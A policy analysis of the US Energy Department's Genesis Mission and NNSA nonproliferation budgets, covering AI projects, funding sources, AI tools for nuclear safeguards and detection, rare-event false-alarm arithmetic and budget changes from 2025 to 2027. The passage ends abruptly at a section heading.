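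The Institute for Progress found that the challenges came largely from research already under way at the laboratories. It criticises the department for pursuing too many goals at once, noting that the Manhattan Project had one and Genesis has 26. It also wants goals that Congress can measure. The nuclear power challenge has targets of at least halving schedules and cutting operating costs by more than 50%, but the nonproliferation challenge has no numerical target, so in five years it will be hard to say whether it succeeded.

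### The eight nuclear-security challenges

The NNSA is responsible for eight of the challenges, and five of these would apply AI to making and maintaining warheads. In the challenge on weapon materials, simulations would identify promising candidates, robotic laboratories would test them, and software would assemble the evidence that a material is fit for use. AI agents would also invent and test new methods of purifying plutonium and show scientists only the best ones. The department expects this to cut months of development to days.

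This challenge is in tension with the NNSA's testing of commercial models. An AI system that could invent good ways to purify plutonium would have some of the dangerous knowledge that the agency's evaluators look for, and the NNSA would have to protect the system as carefully as a weapon design. The department mentions oversight and safety but does not discuss what would happen if someone stole the system.

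Another challenge addresses the handover of designs from the weapons laboratories to the production plants, a process the department calls slow and inefficient. It wants "digital twins", computer models that track a real object or process, so that designers can find out early whether a plant can make a part. A related challenge would use AI to plan experiments at scarce test facilities, adjust them as they run and get more information from each one, reducing the number of costly physical tests.

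The NNSA also wants to digitise eight decades of nuclear records, many of them on paper or film. Software would read the text, interpret the photographs and drawings, and reconstruct three-dimensional shapes for use in simulations. The archive could help weapon designers who have never seen a nuclear test, and the department says it could also be used for treaty verification. The archive would also bring together secrets now stored in many separate places, so access controls would be very important.

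The last of the weapons challenges, "Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety", would use language models to read the safety rules for hazardous facilities, draft safety analyses and write work plans. The goal is to cut planning and documentation time by more than half. The AI Now Institute's warning about small AI errors in civil reactor permitting applies here too, especially if reviewers receive twice as many documents and so have half as long to check each one.

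Two challenges deal with nuclear emergencies. The NNSA's emergency teams now depend on manual review and on AI models that cannot adapt as new data arrives. A new system would combine radiation readings, simulations and intelligence reports, and is intended to cut the time between detection and response from days to hours. A second system would trace seized material or the debris from an explosion to its source. The department presents this second system mainly as a deterrent, since a government that expects to be identified has more reason to keep its material from terrorists.

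The nonproliferation challenge would use AI to combine satellite images, sensor readings, public information and government data, and to look for small signs of a hidden weapons programme. The AI would give analysts the evidence it found, with a confidence score. The department argues that people cannot keep up with the growing amount of data by hand, particularly as more countries build nuclear power plants.

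It is unclear whether the challenge of detecting proliferation still has the same priority. In July 2026 the White House extended Genesis to the whole government and published a new list of challenges. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) names three that involve the NNSA: designing weapon components, developing weapon materials and tracing nuclear material. It does not name detecting proliferation, but the White House introduced the list as examples, so the omission does not show that the challenge was dropped.

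### The first projects

In March 2026 the department invited research teams to apply for $293 million. Small projects could get $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to test an idea (Phase I), and larger teams could get $6 million to $15 million over three years (Phase II). The call covered 17 of the 26 challenges, plus four technical topics, including cybersecurity for AI-driven research. It left out all eight nuclear-security challenges because the NNSA would handle those "through a separate mechanism". The NNSA has not published a comparable list of projects or a budget for that mechanism.

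The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 applications, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*, and chose 278 on July 22. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a three-year project to design and run nuclear power plants with AI, at $60 million, four times the maximum in the original call. Selection did not guarantee payment, because the department could still cancel during negotiations, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

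Los Alamos leads seven projects and is a partner in 19 others. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026) gives their titles. The subjects are:

- testing and approving nuclear reactor fuel;
- turning scientific problems into computer code;
- the way rock fractures in the Earth's upper crust;
- the lifetime of structural materials in fusion reactors;
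- getting more energy out of underground reservoirs;
- an AI system called ArchEvolve that evolves designs;
- the use of ocean and ice data to predict water supply.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others* describes a similar mix of projects. One models how tiny particles affect clouds, and another models wind and combustion. A third maps critical minerals during drilling, and a fourth studies geothermal systems. A fifth develops materials that can survive inside a fusion reactor. The sixth, Agent Bayes, is meant to help scientists design experiments and weigh competing theories against the evidence.

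None of these 13 projects is about weapons, nonproliferation or AI safety. Agent Bayes comes closest to safety, because an AI system that handles uncertainty well should make fewer confident mistakes. But it is meant to improve science, so it does not count as safety work under the rule used for the challenges. Livermore leads ten more projects, in fields from fusion to biology, according to the lab's *LLNL selected to lead 10 projects under DOE’s Genesis Mission*.

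The awards are also too small to absorb many people. Suppose a full-time scientist costs a laboratory $500,000 a year, including overheads. The largest Phase I award would then pay for two people for nine months. If all 13 projects at Los Alamos and Sandia are Phase I awards, as the laboratories' announcements suggest, they would employ at most about 26 people at a time, at two laboratories with some 27,000 permanent employees between them. Most people who study clouds or fusion materials would not otherwise be working on nonproliferation. Geophysicists are a possible exception, because knowledge of how rock breaks also helps to detect underground nuclear tests.

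On October 8 the department announced another 12 large awards, worth $159 million, and six small ones. By then it had begun to call AI "Super Intelligence", as the White House does, but the research looks much the same as before. Projects in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include a computer model of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures, a search for geothermal energy and rugged microchips for space. The department counted 297 projects in the first year, although its two announcements add up to 296.

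### How much money there is

Reports on Genesis mix up several sums that come from different places:

| Sum | What it is for | Who pays | Has Congress provided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $320 million | First awards, December 2025 | Mainly the Office of Science and the laboratories' own research funds | Yes |
| $293 million | The first call for projects, March 2026 | The Office of Science and the department's energy and cleanup offices | Yes, in their general budgets |
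| $1.2 billion | Computers and quantum research, requested for fiscal year 2027 | Money once meant for hydrogen projects | No |
| More than $5 billion | Commitments by federal agencies, July 2026 | The budgets of more than 15 agencies | Only in part |

The $320 million went towards building the platform, according to the Institute for Progress. Some of it came from the budget law of July 2025, which gave the department $150 million for civilian AI research and the NNSA another $115 million. Most of the $320 million and the $293 million came from annual appropriations or from Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a programme that lets laboratories choose some of their own research. The Institute for Progress does not say how much came from each source.

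The $1.2 billion would go to a new Office of AI and Quantum to run Lux, Equinox and Solstice and support quantum computing. The White House wanted to take the money from funds that Congress had approved under President Biden for hydrogen production hubs. The department's headline total therefore excluded it, which made the request look smaller than it was.

Both the House and the Senate have rejected the request. The House bill would provide $60 million for Equinox and Lux, AIP reported. In November 2026, Senate appropriators released a draft that would let three of the department's offices spend up to a combined total of about $467.8 million on Genesis. That amount is 39% of the request, and it is a ceiling on spending rather than a grant of new money. Congress has not yet agreed on a bill, so the department is operating at its 2026 funding level under a stopgap law that expires on December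 11.

The $5 billion figure is the most misleading, because the money belongs to many agencies and the White House counts datasets and research facilities among their contributions. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) calls the programme "the DOE's $5 billion Genesis Mission", and *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) also gives the sum without a breakdown.

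AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) lists some of the contributions to the $5 billion. The Energy Department was to provide more than $250 million for research awards, about a twentieth of the total. The Pentagon planned over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027, and NASA expected to contribute over $100 million over several years. These contributions add up to about $1.85 billion, and the largest of them, the Pentagon's money for 2027, still depended on Congress when the White House announced it.

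Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs Genesis, told FedScoop in November that "we are limited by funding" and that he had no bigger priority than Congress.

### Did Genesis take money from other research?

On November 20, 2025, before the President had signed the order, the department announced separate offices for fusion and for AI and quantum research. Adrian Cho reported scientists' fears that the department would carve these offices out of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. In March 2026 the department said it would merge the Office of Science's divisions for high-energy physics and nuclear physics. It cited synergy, but physicists expected their programmes to shrink to help pay for Genesis. Others thought the department was merging the divisions because it had lost so many staff.

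The 2027 budget request added to the suspicion because it would cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13%, and give a similar sum, $1.2 billion, to the AI office. The $1.2 billion would have come from the hydrogen hubs, however. Congress has not accepted the cut, and the House bill would raise the Office of Science's budget by 1%.

The first awards are better evidence that Genesis diverted money from other research. Congress had not given Genesis a large budget of its own in fiscal year 2026, so most of the money had to come from existing research accounts. Without Genesis, the Office of Science would probably have spent its share on other projects. But other research may have lost less than the amount of the awards, because some Genesis projects continue AI work the office was already funding.

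The amounts are modest relative to the Office of Science's budget of about $8.2 billion a year. The whole $293 million call equals less than 4% of that budget, and other offices paid part of it. Griffin (2026), in *DOE’s AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, puts the share at nearly 10%, which does not fit these figures. Even if the Office of Science had paid for both the $293 million and the $320 million in a single year, the total would be about 7%. Losing a few per cent can still hurt a small field. Much of the office's budget goes to running large machines that it cannot easily switch off, so cuts tend to fall on research grants.

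Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned in January 2026 that the federal programme behind a grant he hoped to renew was ending. He then won Genesis money because his laboratory already used AI to design genomes. He told Riddle that he was fortunate, and a colleague whose work had no use for AI might have been left without funding. His case shows that federal money for AI was easier to get, but not that the Energy Department moved his old grant into Genesis.

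Some critics object less to Genesis than to the cuts around it. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the awards but worried that President Trump also wanted to cut the National Science Foundation by 55% (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, was also enthusiastic about Genesis but told a hearing that cancelled grants and the firing of scientists would damage it, according to AIP.

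Gil denied the main charge, that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, in an interview published on November 20 (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He may be right in a narrow sense, since Congress voted the money for research and the department spent it on research. But a physicist who lost a grant to an AI project would still call that a diversion. On the present evidence, Genesis probably displaced some open science, but nobody outside the department can say how much. The department could settle much of the argument by publishing what each division of the Office of Science spent on new grants before and after Genesis began.

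The disputed money came from the Office of Science, not from nonproliferation work, which has a separate account. The NNSA did not help pay for the $293 million call. The one small, indirect link is that nonproliferation sponsors also pay the overhead charges that fund the laboratories' own research, and some of that money went to Genesis, though the sponsors would have paid the charges anyway.

The NNSA's separate mechanism for the eight nuclear-security challenges is harder to judge. If the agency pays for the proliferation challenge from its nonproliferation research budget, the new AI tools will compete for money with other ways of detecting secret weapons programmes, such as better radiation sensors.

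## AI used to detect and prevent nuclear proliferation

The NNSA's nonproliferation research budget pays for AI tools that look for hidden weapons programmes and help international inspectors. The same money could fund other detection research, so whether the tools are the better investment depends on how well they work. The best results so far are in reviewing surveillance video, which is a narrow and repetitive task. There is much less evidence that AI can find a secret site.

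### Surveillance video

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on cameras to watch nuclear sites between inspections, and it maintained more than 1,300 of them in 2021. At some facilities, inspectors spend several person-days reviewing a month of footage, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*.

Much of this work concerns spent fuel, which contains plutonium. Inspectors therefore want to know about every heavy cask that leaves a cooling pond. Their usual software flags anything that moves, including a worker walking past.

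Sandia and Brookhaven, another national laboratory, helped IAEA staff train a neural network to recognise the casks. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) reports a mean average precision of 92.9% on 475 surveillance images. This score combines how many casks the network finds with how accurately it marks them, so it is not the percentage of casks found.

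A later version tracks cask movements at power plants with Canadian-designed CANDU reactors. Cameras send footage to the agency's servers, the network flags events in it, and the inspectors' review software displays those events with a partly completed report. Inspectors still decide what each event means. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) calls the system's accuracy "far superior" to that of motion detection, though the paper's summary doesn't quantify the difference. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a report on an expert workshop, lists video review among the tasks that AI already improves.

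The clearest figure comes from Europe, where Euratom, the European Union's safeguards inspectorate, is introducing a similar tool developed by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to the centre's own figures, published in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool cut the number of events needing manual review from 700 in six months to 11, or by 98%. The centre also claims that the tool still spots everything that matters, which is harder to prove because someone has to check the footage the tool ignored.

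Video review suits AI well because the cameras are fixed, a cask looks much the same each time, and power plants move fuel often enough to provide training examples.

### Seals

Sandia National Laboratories is developing an assistant called Inspecta to help inspectors check the numbered metal seals they attach to containers after checking the contents. On later visits, inspectors compare the seal numbers with a paper list, look for signs of tampering and pull on the wire. The NNSA's nonproliferation office pays for the project, according to Sandia's *Inspecta Technical Report* (2024).

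Smartt, Dorawa and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Robotics to Support International Nuclear Safeguards*, describe a phone app for inspectors that takes spoken commands, reads numbers through the camera and ticks them off a list. It runs entirely on the phone because the team assumed inspectors would have no internet connection inside a nuclear facility. The team is also training a four-legged robot to find containers and photograph their seals, which would reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. They trained the robot's vision system first on pictures of everyday objects, then on over a million synthetic images of containers, and finally on photographs taken in Sandia's laboratory.

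In 2024 Inspecta was still a prototype, and Sandia was testing it on 55-gallon drums. The app replaces the paper list, but the inspector still has to pull on the wire. If a check took 90 seconds and matching the numbers took 20 (both hypothetical figures), even a perfect app would save about 22% of the time.

### Earthquakes and explosions

SeisModal's developers want one model that can handle many kinds of nonproliferation data with little retraining. They started with earthquakes because the data are public and plentiful. The project is part of a wider effort called Steel Thread, which involves scientists from five national laboratories, including all three weapons laboratories. The nonproliferation research office funds Steel Thread, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026).

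Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Earthquake Data Provide Solid Footing for AI Foundation Science Model* describes a database of more than 16,000 seismic events, with ground-motion signals, locations, times, text and images. Munikoti, Stewart and Vasquez (2026) used this database to train a model to answer questions about seismic events. They started with an existing model that handles several types of data and added a component for reading signals over time. They report that their model outperformed general-purpose models, which had particular trouble with the signals.

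General-purpose models improve quickly, so SeisModal's lead over them may not last. Answering questions about earthquakes is also a very different task from detecting a secret nuclear test. Seismologists tell explosions from earthquakes by differences in their waves, which arise because an explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while an earthquake usually makes two blocks of rock slide past each other. The organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban already uses machine learning for this, combining seismic data with underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactive material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). A comparison with general-purpose models doesn't show whether SeisModal identifies small explosions better than those methods do, which someone monitoring the ban would want to know.

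Field experiments may provide better evidence. In fiscal year 2027, the Department of Energy plans to conduct low-yield explosion experiments and use AI to identify and interpret events faster. These experiments can supply known examples of the small, well-hidden blasts that a monitoring system most needs to recognise.

### Why rare events are hard

Power plants move spent fuel regularly, but secret enrichment plants are extremely rare. As with Anthropic's nuclear classifier, even an accurate detector can therefore produce more false alarms than correct flags.

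A hypothetical system examines 10,000 industrial sites, five of which are illicit. It detects 95% of illicit sites and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. On average, analysts receive about 105 flags, of which about five are correct and about 100 are false alarms.

If each flag takes three days to investigate, the analysts need 315 days, including 300 on innocent sites. That is still far less than the 30,000 days it would take to examine every site. But the analysts may become less careful after dismissing 20 flags in a row, and the system has about a 23% chance of missing at least one of the five illicit sites.

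The workload also depends on how often the system runs. If it ran every month and wrongly flagged different sites each time, it would produce about 1,200 false flags a year, enough to occupy 16 full-time analysts. But many of the same innocent sites would probably reappear, and analysts would learn to dismiss them.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than detecting every illicit site:

| System | Average number of flags | Share of flags that are right |
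|---|---|---|
| Detects 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 105 | 4.5% |
| Detects 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 105 | 4.8% |
| Detects 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 15 | 32% |
| Two independent systems like the first, counting only sites that both flag | 5.5 | 82% |

Requiring two systems to agree lowers the detection rate from 95% to about 90% but removes nearly all the false alarms, as the last row shows. This explains the interest in combining satellite images, sensor readings and text, which is also the aim of the Genesis Mission's proliferation challenge.

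The 82% is too optimistic, however, because it holds only if the two systems make unrelated mistakes. A legitimate chemical plant that gives off heat, buys unusual pumps and keeps visitors out could look suspicious in both satellite images and trade records.

### Scarce examples and unexplained answers

The 95% and 1% in the example are invented, and the real rates would be hard to measure. Measuring a detection rate requires testing the system on known cases, and few secret nuclear sites have ever been discovered. If a detector found all ten sites in a test, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level.

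The Oak Ridge report *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons for the shortage of training data. Images of nuclear sites can be too sensitive to share, and a state can take many routes to a weapon. The IAEA acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, up from 556 in 2017, but an image is of limited use for training until an expert labels it.

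The laboratories have two partial solutions. One is to use synthetic data, such as the million container images used for Inspecta, though a network trained on artificial images may do worse on real ones. The other is to automate the labelling. *Curation and Dissemination of Complex Multi-modal Data Sets for Radiation Detection* (Abgrall, Bandstra and colleagues, 2025) describes a sensor network in Chicago that automatically labels its radiation readings and the surrounding conditions. Context helps explain the readings because rain can wash natural radioactivity out of the air, and a passing hospital patient may carry medical isotopes. The project gives other researchers data for developing detection methods, but the data come from ordinary city life and include few, if any, real threats.

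*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* is cautious about automatic detection, partly because governments disguise the signs of nuclear work. A detector trained on past sites may miss one whose builders studied how inspectors found the others. Parada and colleagues add that a state could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide its own work or to incriminate a rival. Altering images to hide sites is an old practice. A Swedish agency once edited aerial photographs to cover the buildings of a government headquarters with trees and fields.

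Unexplained AI results are a particular problem for inspectors. If the IAEA suspects a state of hiding nuclear material, it has to present evidence that other governments can examine, and a model's score for a site is not enough. Participants in the IAEA's 2025 workshop accepted that AI decisions may not always be explainable and said that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. They also recommended considering smaller, more transparent models for some tasks.

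Some tools give experts more evidence for checking their results. *Improvement of Nuclide Detection through Graph Spectroscopic Analysis Framework* (2025), partly funded by the NNSA, applies a model to the energies of detected radiation. The model picked out the peaks expected for each radioactive substance, and a physicist can compare those peaks with standard tables. For text, Parada and colleagues suggest having a language model answer from a library of documents, so that analysts can see which passages it used. The model can still misread those passages, but an analyst can catch the mistake.

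The *White Paper on Software Infrastructure for Advanced Nuclear Physics Computing* (2025) lists "reliable detection of rare events" and investment in benchmarks for testing AI among the nonproliferation office's research areas. Good methods for measuring when a model fails on rare cases could also help AI safety work, since developers of other AI systems face the same problem.

### Export controls on AI chips

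The Nonproliferation and Arms Control programme advises on export licences. When a US company wants to sell a specialised pump or high-strength metal abroad, laboratory experts help judge whether the buyer could use it in a weapons programme. The programme plans roughly 10,000 technical reviews in fiscal year 2027.

It also wants to give the laboratories more staff and equipment for work on semiconductors and chipmaking equipment. The laboratories' experts would identify which products are dangerous to export and help design controls on them. The effort also covers quantum technology, advanced manufacturing and hypersonics.

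This is arguably nonproliferation work. Powerful computers help states simulate nuclear weapons, and the United States restricted exports of supercomputers for that reason long before the current interest in AI. A smuggling network that buys chips through a shell company might also buy centrifuge parts, so investigators can learn about one trade from the other.

But the programme also aims to protect US industry from "international competitors", which is a different purpose from preventing proliferation. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so limiting its access to AI chips does not stop it from becoming a nuclear power, though it may slow improvements to its arsenal. The two purposes also require different expertise. An engineer who understands chip manufacturing can't necessarily tell whether a metal tube is suitable for a centrifuge.

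The budget suggests that chips are mostly an additional task. Funding for the part of the programme that covers export controls would grow about 1%, from $48.6 million in 2026 to $49.2 million in 2027. The $569,000 increase is roughly the annual cost of one laboratory scientist, and inflation could easily cancel it out.

The year before, from 2025 to 2026, this part of the programme grew by 16%, from $41.7 million, while monitoring and verification, by contrast, fell by 13%, from $118.1 million to $102.8 million. Monitoring and verification includes support for IAEA inspections and methods for checking warheads under future treaties. The growth may have come at the expense of this work, but the evidence is weak because the growing category also includes ordinary nuclear export controls and help for reactor designers. The budget request neither gives a separate figure for chips nor explains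 the change from 2025 to 2026.

The staffing figures in this example are hypothetical. If each of the 10,000 reviews took four hours, the work would need about 22 full-time people. Moving two of them to semiconductor controls would leave 9% less time for each review unless the programme hired replacements.

Automation could make up some of the difference. The programme is developing "advanced automation tools" to speed up approvals for sharing civil nuclear technology with other countries, and it is expanding its data analysis of supply chains. It does not estimate how many hours these tools will save. Few applicants are likely to be hiding a weapons programme, so the problem of rare events applies here too. A tool that ranks the most suspicious applications first for review seems safer than one that approves the rest automatically.

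### Does AI save labour?

Developers generally promote these tools as a way to save time, but the published results mostly measure accuracy or the number of events flagged, neither of which converts directly into hours saved.

Euratom's tool removed 689 of 700 events (98%) from manual review. The time saved depends on how long an inspector would have needed to dismiss each one. The tool saved about 23 hours over six months if each took two minutes, but less than an hour if each took five seconds.

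The tools also take time to build. The Joint Research Centre says that inspectors train its models, then test and validate them over a long period. If this work took 200 hours and each installation saved 23 hours every six months, one installation would need more than four years to recover the time, but ten could recover it in six months. This is a good reason to start with tasks that many sites share, such as watching casks, and to be more careful about tools for unusual facilities.

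The use of AI in safeguards has nevertheless progressed. In 2023, Shoman, Honnold and colleagues wrote in *INSPECTA 1.0* that AI was not yet widely deployed in safeguards. In 2026, Euratom was introducing its video tool across the European Union.

Safeguards tools mostly save time for inspectors in Vienna and Luxembourg, while specialists at the US laboratories spend time building and testing their own versions. The time an IAEA inspector saves reviewing video does not give a laboratory in New Mexico or Tennessee more time to review export licences. Nonproliferation work as a whole can still gain, especially since Smartt and colleagues expect inspectors' workloads to keep rising as the number of facilities and the amount of spent fuel grow.

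## Nonproliferation budgets from 2025 to 2027

The President's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the NNSA's nonproliferation programmes by $194.2 million, or 10%. Weapons Activities, the account that pays for warheads and most of the weapons laboratories' computers, would grow by $7.06 billion. Congress has not yet agreed to any of these changes. AI work is expanding at the same time, but the budget figures give little evidence that it is taking money from nonproliferation. Most of the money that nonproliferation would lose would stay in the same account and go to counterterrorism and emergency response, and the largest single cut comes from moving plutonium work into the weapons programme.

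### A flat total

The table gives the main lines of the account, in millions of dollars, from the Department of Energy's budget justification. The last row shows Weapons Activities for comparison.

| Programme | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Material Security | 492.0 | 525.3 | 390.6 | −26% |
| Material Management and Minimization | 328.1 | 328.0 | 265.8 | −19% |
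| Nonproliferation and Arms Control | 227.0 | 212.0 | 214.5 | +1% |
| Nonproliferation research | 777.9 | 808.8 | 819.0 | +1% |
| Construction (plutonium disposal) | 40.0 | 10.0 | 0 | −100% |
| All nonproliferation programmes | 1,865.0 | 1,884.0 | 1,689.9 | −10% |
| Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation | 507.1 | 498.3 | 650.6 | +31% |
| Emergency Management | 23.8 | 33.1 | 35.0 | +6% |
| Contractor pensions | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.1 | (from almost nothing) |
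| Unspent money from earlier years | 0 | −49.0 | 0 | |
| Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account | 2,396.0 | 2,367.0 | 2,389.6 | +1% |
| Weapons Activities account | 19,293.0 | 20,378.0 | 27,441.2 | +35% |

The account as a whole appears to grow by 1%, partly because Congress covered $49.0 million of its 2026 costs with unspent money from earlier years. Including that money, the programmes had $2,416.0 million in 2026, and the request is 1% less than that. The National Nuclear Security Administration shows both figures in its budget overview.

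Nonproliferation would lose $194.2 million, while counterterrorism and emergency response together would gain $154.1 million. Another $13.6 million would go to pensions for people the University of California employed at Los Alamos and Livermore. Nonproliferation's share of the account would drop from 78% to 71% in a year, a shift that the account's total doesn't show.

### What the money buys

Global Material Security, which would lose the most, has three parts. International Nuclear Security helps other countries guard nuclear material against theft and power plants against sabotage. Radiological Security deals with the radioactive sources in hospitals and factories that a terrorist could use in a dirty bomb. It plans to remove 700 unwanted sources in 2027, 600 of them in the United States. Congress has also set a legal deadline of the end of 2027 for eliminating every caesium blood irradiator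 in the country, and 47 of the 436 were left at the end of 2025.

The third part, Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence, gives foreign police and border guards radiation detectors and training. According to the department, its partners have intercepted dozens of radioactive sources and hundreds of kilograms of nuclear material.

Material Management and Minimization tries to reduce the amount of weapons-usable material in the world. It converts research reactors from highly enriched uranium to fuel that is much harder to use in a bomb, and by September 2025 it had converted or confirmed the shutdown of 111 reactors and isotope plants. Some of its work is industrial policy, such as its plan to help produce up to 1.5 tonnes of uranium oxide in 2027 for companies building advanced reactors in the United States.

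Funding for one part of this programme, removing nuclear material from other countries, would rise by 83%, from $37.7 million to $68.9 million. The increase would pay for casks and a mobile crane to remove spent fuel at short notice, and for sending equipment to Norway to melt down and dilute its remaining highly enriched uranium. The target for 2027 is only 15 kilograms of weapons-usable material, so the money would mostly pay for emergency readiness.

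The Nonproliferation and Arms Control programme reviews export licences and supports international inspections. Its budget would rise by 1%, although its job now includes helping the IAEA find out what is left of Iran's nuclear programme after American military operations there.

The research programme has four budget lines. The largest, at $318.4 million, funds work to detect nuclear explosions and build satellite sensors. Another $296.2 million is for detecting secret weapons programmes, which includes much of the AI work, and $174.4 million is for maintaining expertise in subjects such as enrichment. Funding for research on tracing seized material would fall by 21%, to $30.0 million.

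Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation runs the teams that respond to nuclear emergencies. It also includes Nuclear Threat Science.

### Funding before 2027

The account was larger in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, when Congress provided $2.490 billion and $2.581 billion. In its funding law for 2025, passed eight months before the Genesis Mission began, Congress cut the account by $185 million and raised Weapons Activities by the same amount, from $19.108 billion to $19.293 billion. This looks like a direct shift of money from nonproliferation to weapons.

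For 2026 the President asked for about $2.285 billion for nonproliferation, 5% less than the year before. His request would have cut the agencies in the energy and water bill more, by 11% overall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. The House bill would have cut the nonproliferation account by 17%, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

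Congress ultimately provided $2.367 billion, a cut of 1%. Within that total, the nonproliferation programmes received $19.0 million more than in 2025, a slight increase in the year the Genesis Mission began. The $194.2 million cut to their funding was requested but has not been enacted.

### The official reasons

The department gives a reason for each of the large cuts:

| Line | Change (millions) | Department's reason |
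|---|---|---|
| Plutonium Management | −$68.0 | A Los Alamos facility moves to the weapons programme, and there is less plutonium to dispose of |
| Radiological Security | −$64.9 | 2026 money above the request will pay for work in 2027 |
| Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence | −$44.9 | The same |
| Reactor Conversion and Uranium Supply | −$25.4 | The same, partly offset by new uranium work |
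| International Nuclear Security | −$25.0 | The same |
| Plutonium disposal construction | −$10.0 | An executive order halted the project |

The department also says that Global Material Security has become more efficient and now expects partner countries to pay more of the costs. The department does not mention AI in any of these reasons.

Four of the six cuts, worth $160.1 million, rest on the claim that Congress provided more for 2026 than the President requested. Congress did exceed the request for the account, by about $131 million in total before the deduction for old balances. It may have provided less than requested on other lines, which could explain why the two sums differ. The account's money stays available until the NNSA spends it, so carrying projects over into 2027 is legal and ordinary.

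Congress gave the smuggling programme $181.3 million in both 2025 and 2026. The 2026 money was "additional", or above the request, only because the President had asked for a cut, which Congress refused. If the department's explanation accounts for the whole decrease in Global Material Security, the President must have requested roughly $391 million for it in 2026 as well, and the 2027 request proposes the same cut again.

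Averaging the two years gives a fairer picture of how much work the money could support. Global Material Security would have $457.9 million a year across 2026 and 2027, which is 7% less than it received in 2025. The three parts come out differently:

- International Nuclear Security would average $73.5 million, up 14% on 2025. However, it also used $20 million of older money in 2025, and counting that turns the rise into a 13% fall.
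- Radiological Security would average $225.6 million, down 8%.
- The smuggling programme would average $158.9 million, down 12%.

These figures ignore inflation, which makes the falls a little worse.

If leftover money were the only reason for the cut, funding should recover in 2028, once that money is gone. Instead, the department plans to raise Global Material Security funding by 2% a year, to $422.8 million in 2031, still about $103 million below its 2026 level. Budget offices often use a formula for later years, and a steady 2% looks like one. But the department did adjust other lines individually, so it could have planned a recovery for Global Material Security too. Funding for removing nuclear material would drop by 28% in 2028, presumably because the casks and crane will have been bought, and reactor conversion would recover by 11%.

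Leftover money can therefore explain why 2027 might pass without much disruption, but it does not explain well why the budget would stay lower until 2031. The department also says only that the 2027 request is enough for "all planned priority work", not how much work stopped being a priority.

### Asking other countries to pay

The other official reason, cost-sharing, fits a permanent reduction much better. The NNSA wants partner countries to take over running and maintaining American-supplied detectors sooner, and wealthier allies to contribute to projects elsewhere.

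The smuggling programme has a good practical case for spending less per country. It used to install large radiation monitors at border crossings, but intelligence showed that most seizures happen in police operations away from official crossings, where equipment typically costs a fifth as much. These are reasons to change what the programme buys, but whether they also justify a budget cut depends on how many places still need equipment. The department plans to work with only "a limited number" of priority countries.

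Cost-sharing works if the partners pay. A rich country with nuclear power plants probably will, since it has its own reasons to protect them. A poor country on a smuggling route may let the detectors break down, and the smugglers may be heading elsewhere. The department gives no dollar figure for the contributions it expects from partners, so nobody can check whether they would replace the $134.7 million that Global Material Security would lose.

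Calling this spending "foreign assistance" would also be misleading, because Global Material Security spends over 95% of its money through the national laboratories and American businesses. If the cut followed that share, about $128 million of it would fall on them. The programme's foreign partners mostly receive experts' time, training and equipment, so a smaller budget probably means less work for the laboratories' specialists.

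### Los Alamos: a cut that is mostly a transfer

Los Alamos would receive $32.0 million less from the nonproliferation account in 2027 than in 2026. The laboratory runs OpenAI's model on a classified supercomputer and leads seven Genesis projects, so the decrease looks like strong evidence that AI work is crowding out nonproliferation work.

The explanation is in one line. Funding for plutonium management at Los Alamos falls by $57.5 million, which is about 85% of the national cut to that line. The money had supported the Advanced Recovery and Integrated Extraction System (ARIES), equipment that takes plutonium out of old warhead cores and turns it into a powder for disposal. In 2027 the NNSA would hand ARIES to its weapons programme to help make new cores, known as pits. The rest of the laboratory's funding from the account therefore rises:

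−$32.0 million − (−$57.5 million) = +$25.5 million

The people who run ARIES may keep working in the same building with the same material, paid from a different budget. But the change is a loss for nonproliferation, because equipment that helped dispose of weapons plutonium would now help produce weapons. The NNSA made the change to comply with the May 2025 executive order on the nuclear industry, and it needs the pits because Congress requires it to be able to make at least 80 a year. As with the cancelled disposal project, no public evidence links the change to AI.

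The $25.5 million increase at Los Alamos may not all go to nonproliferation work. The same account also pays for counterterrorism work, some of which could be AI evaluation.

### How much AI could have taken

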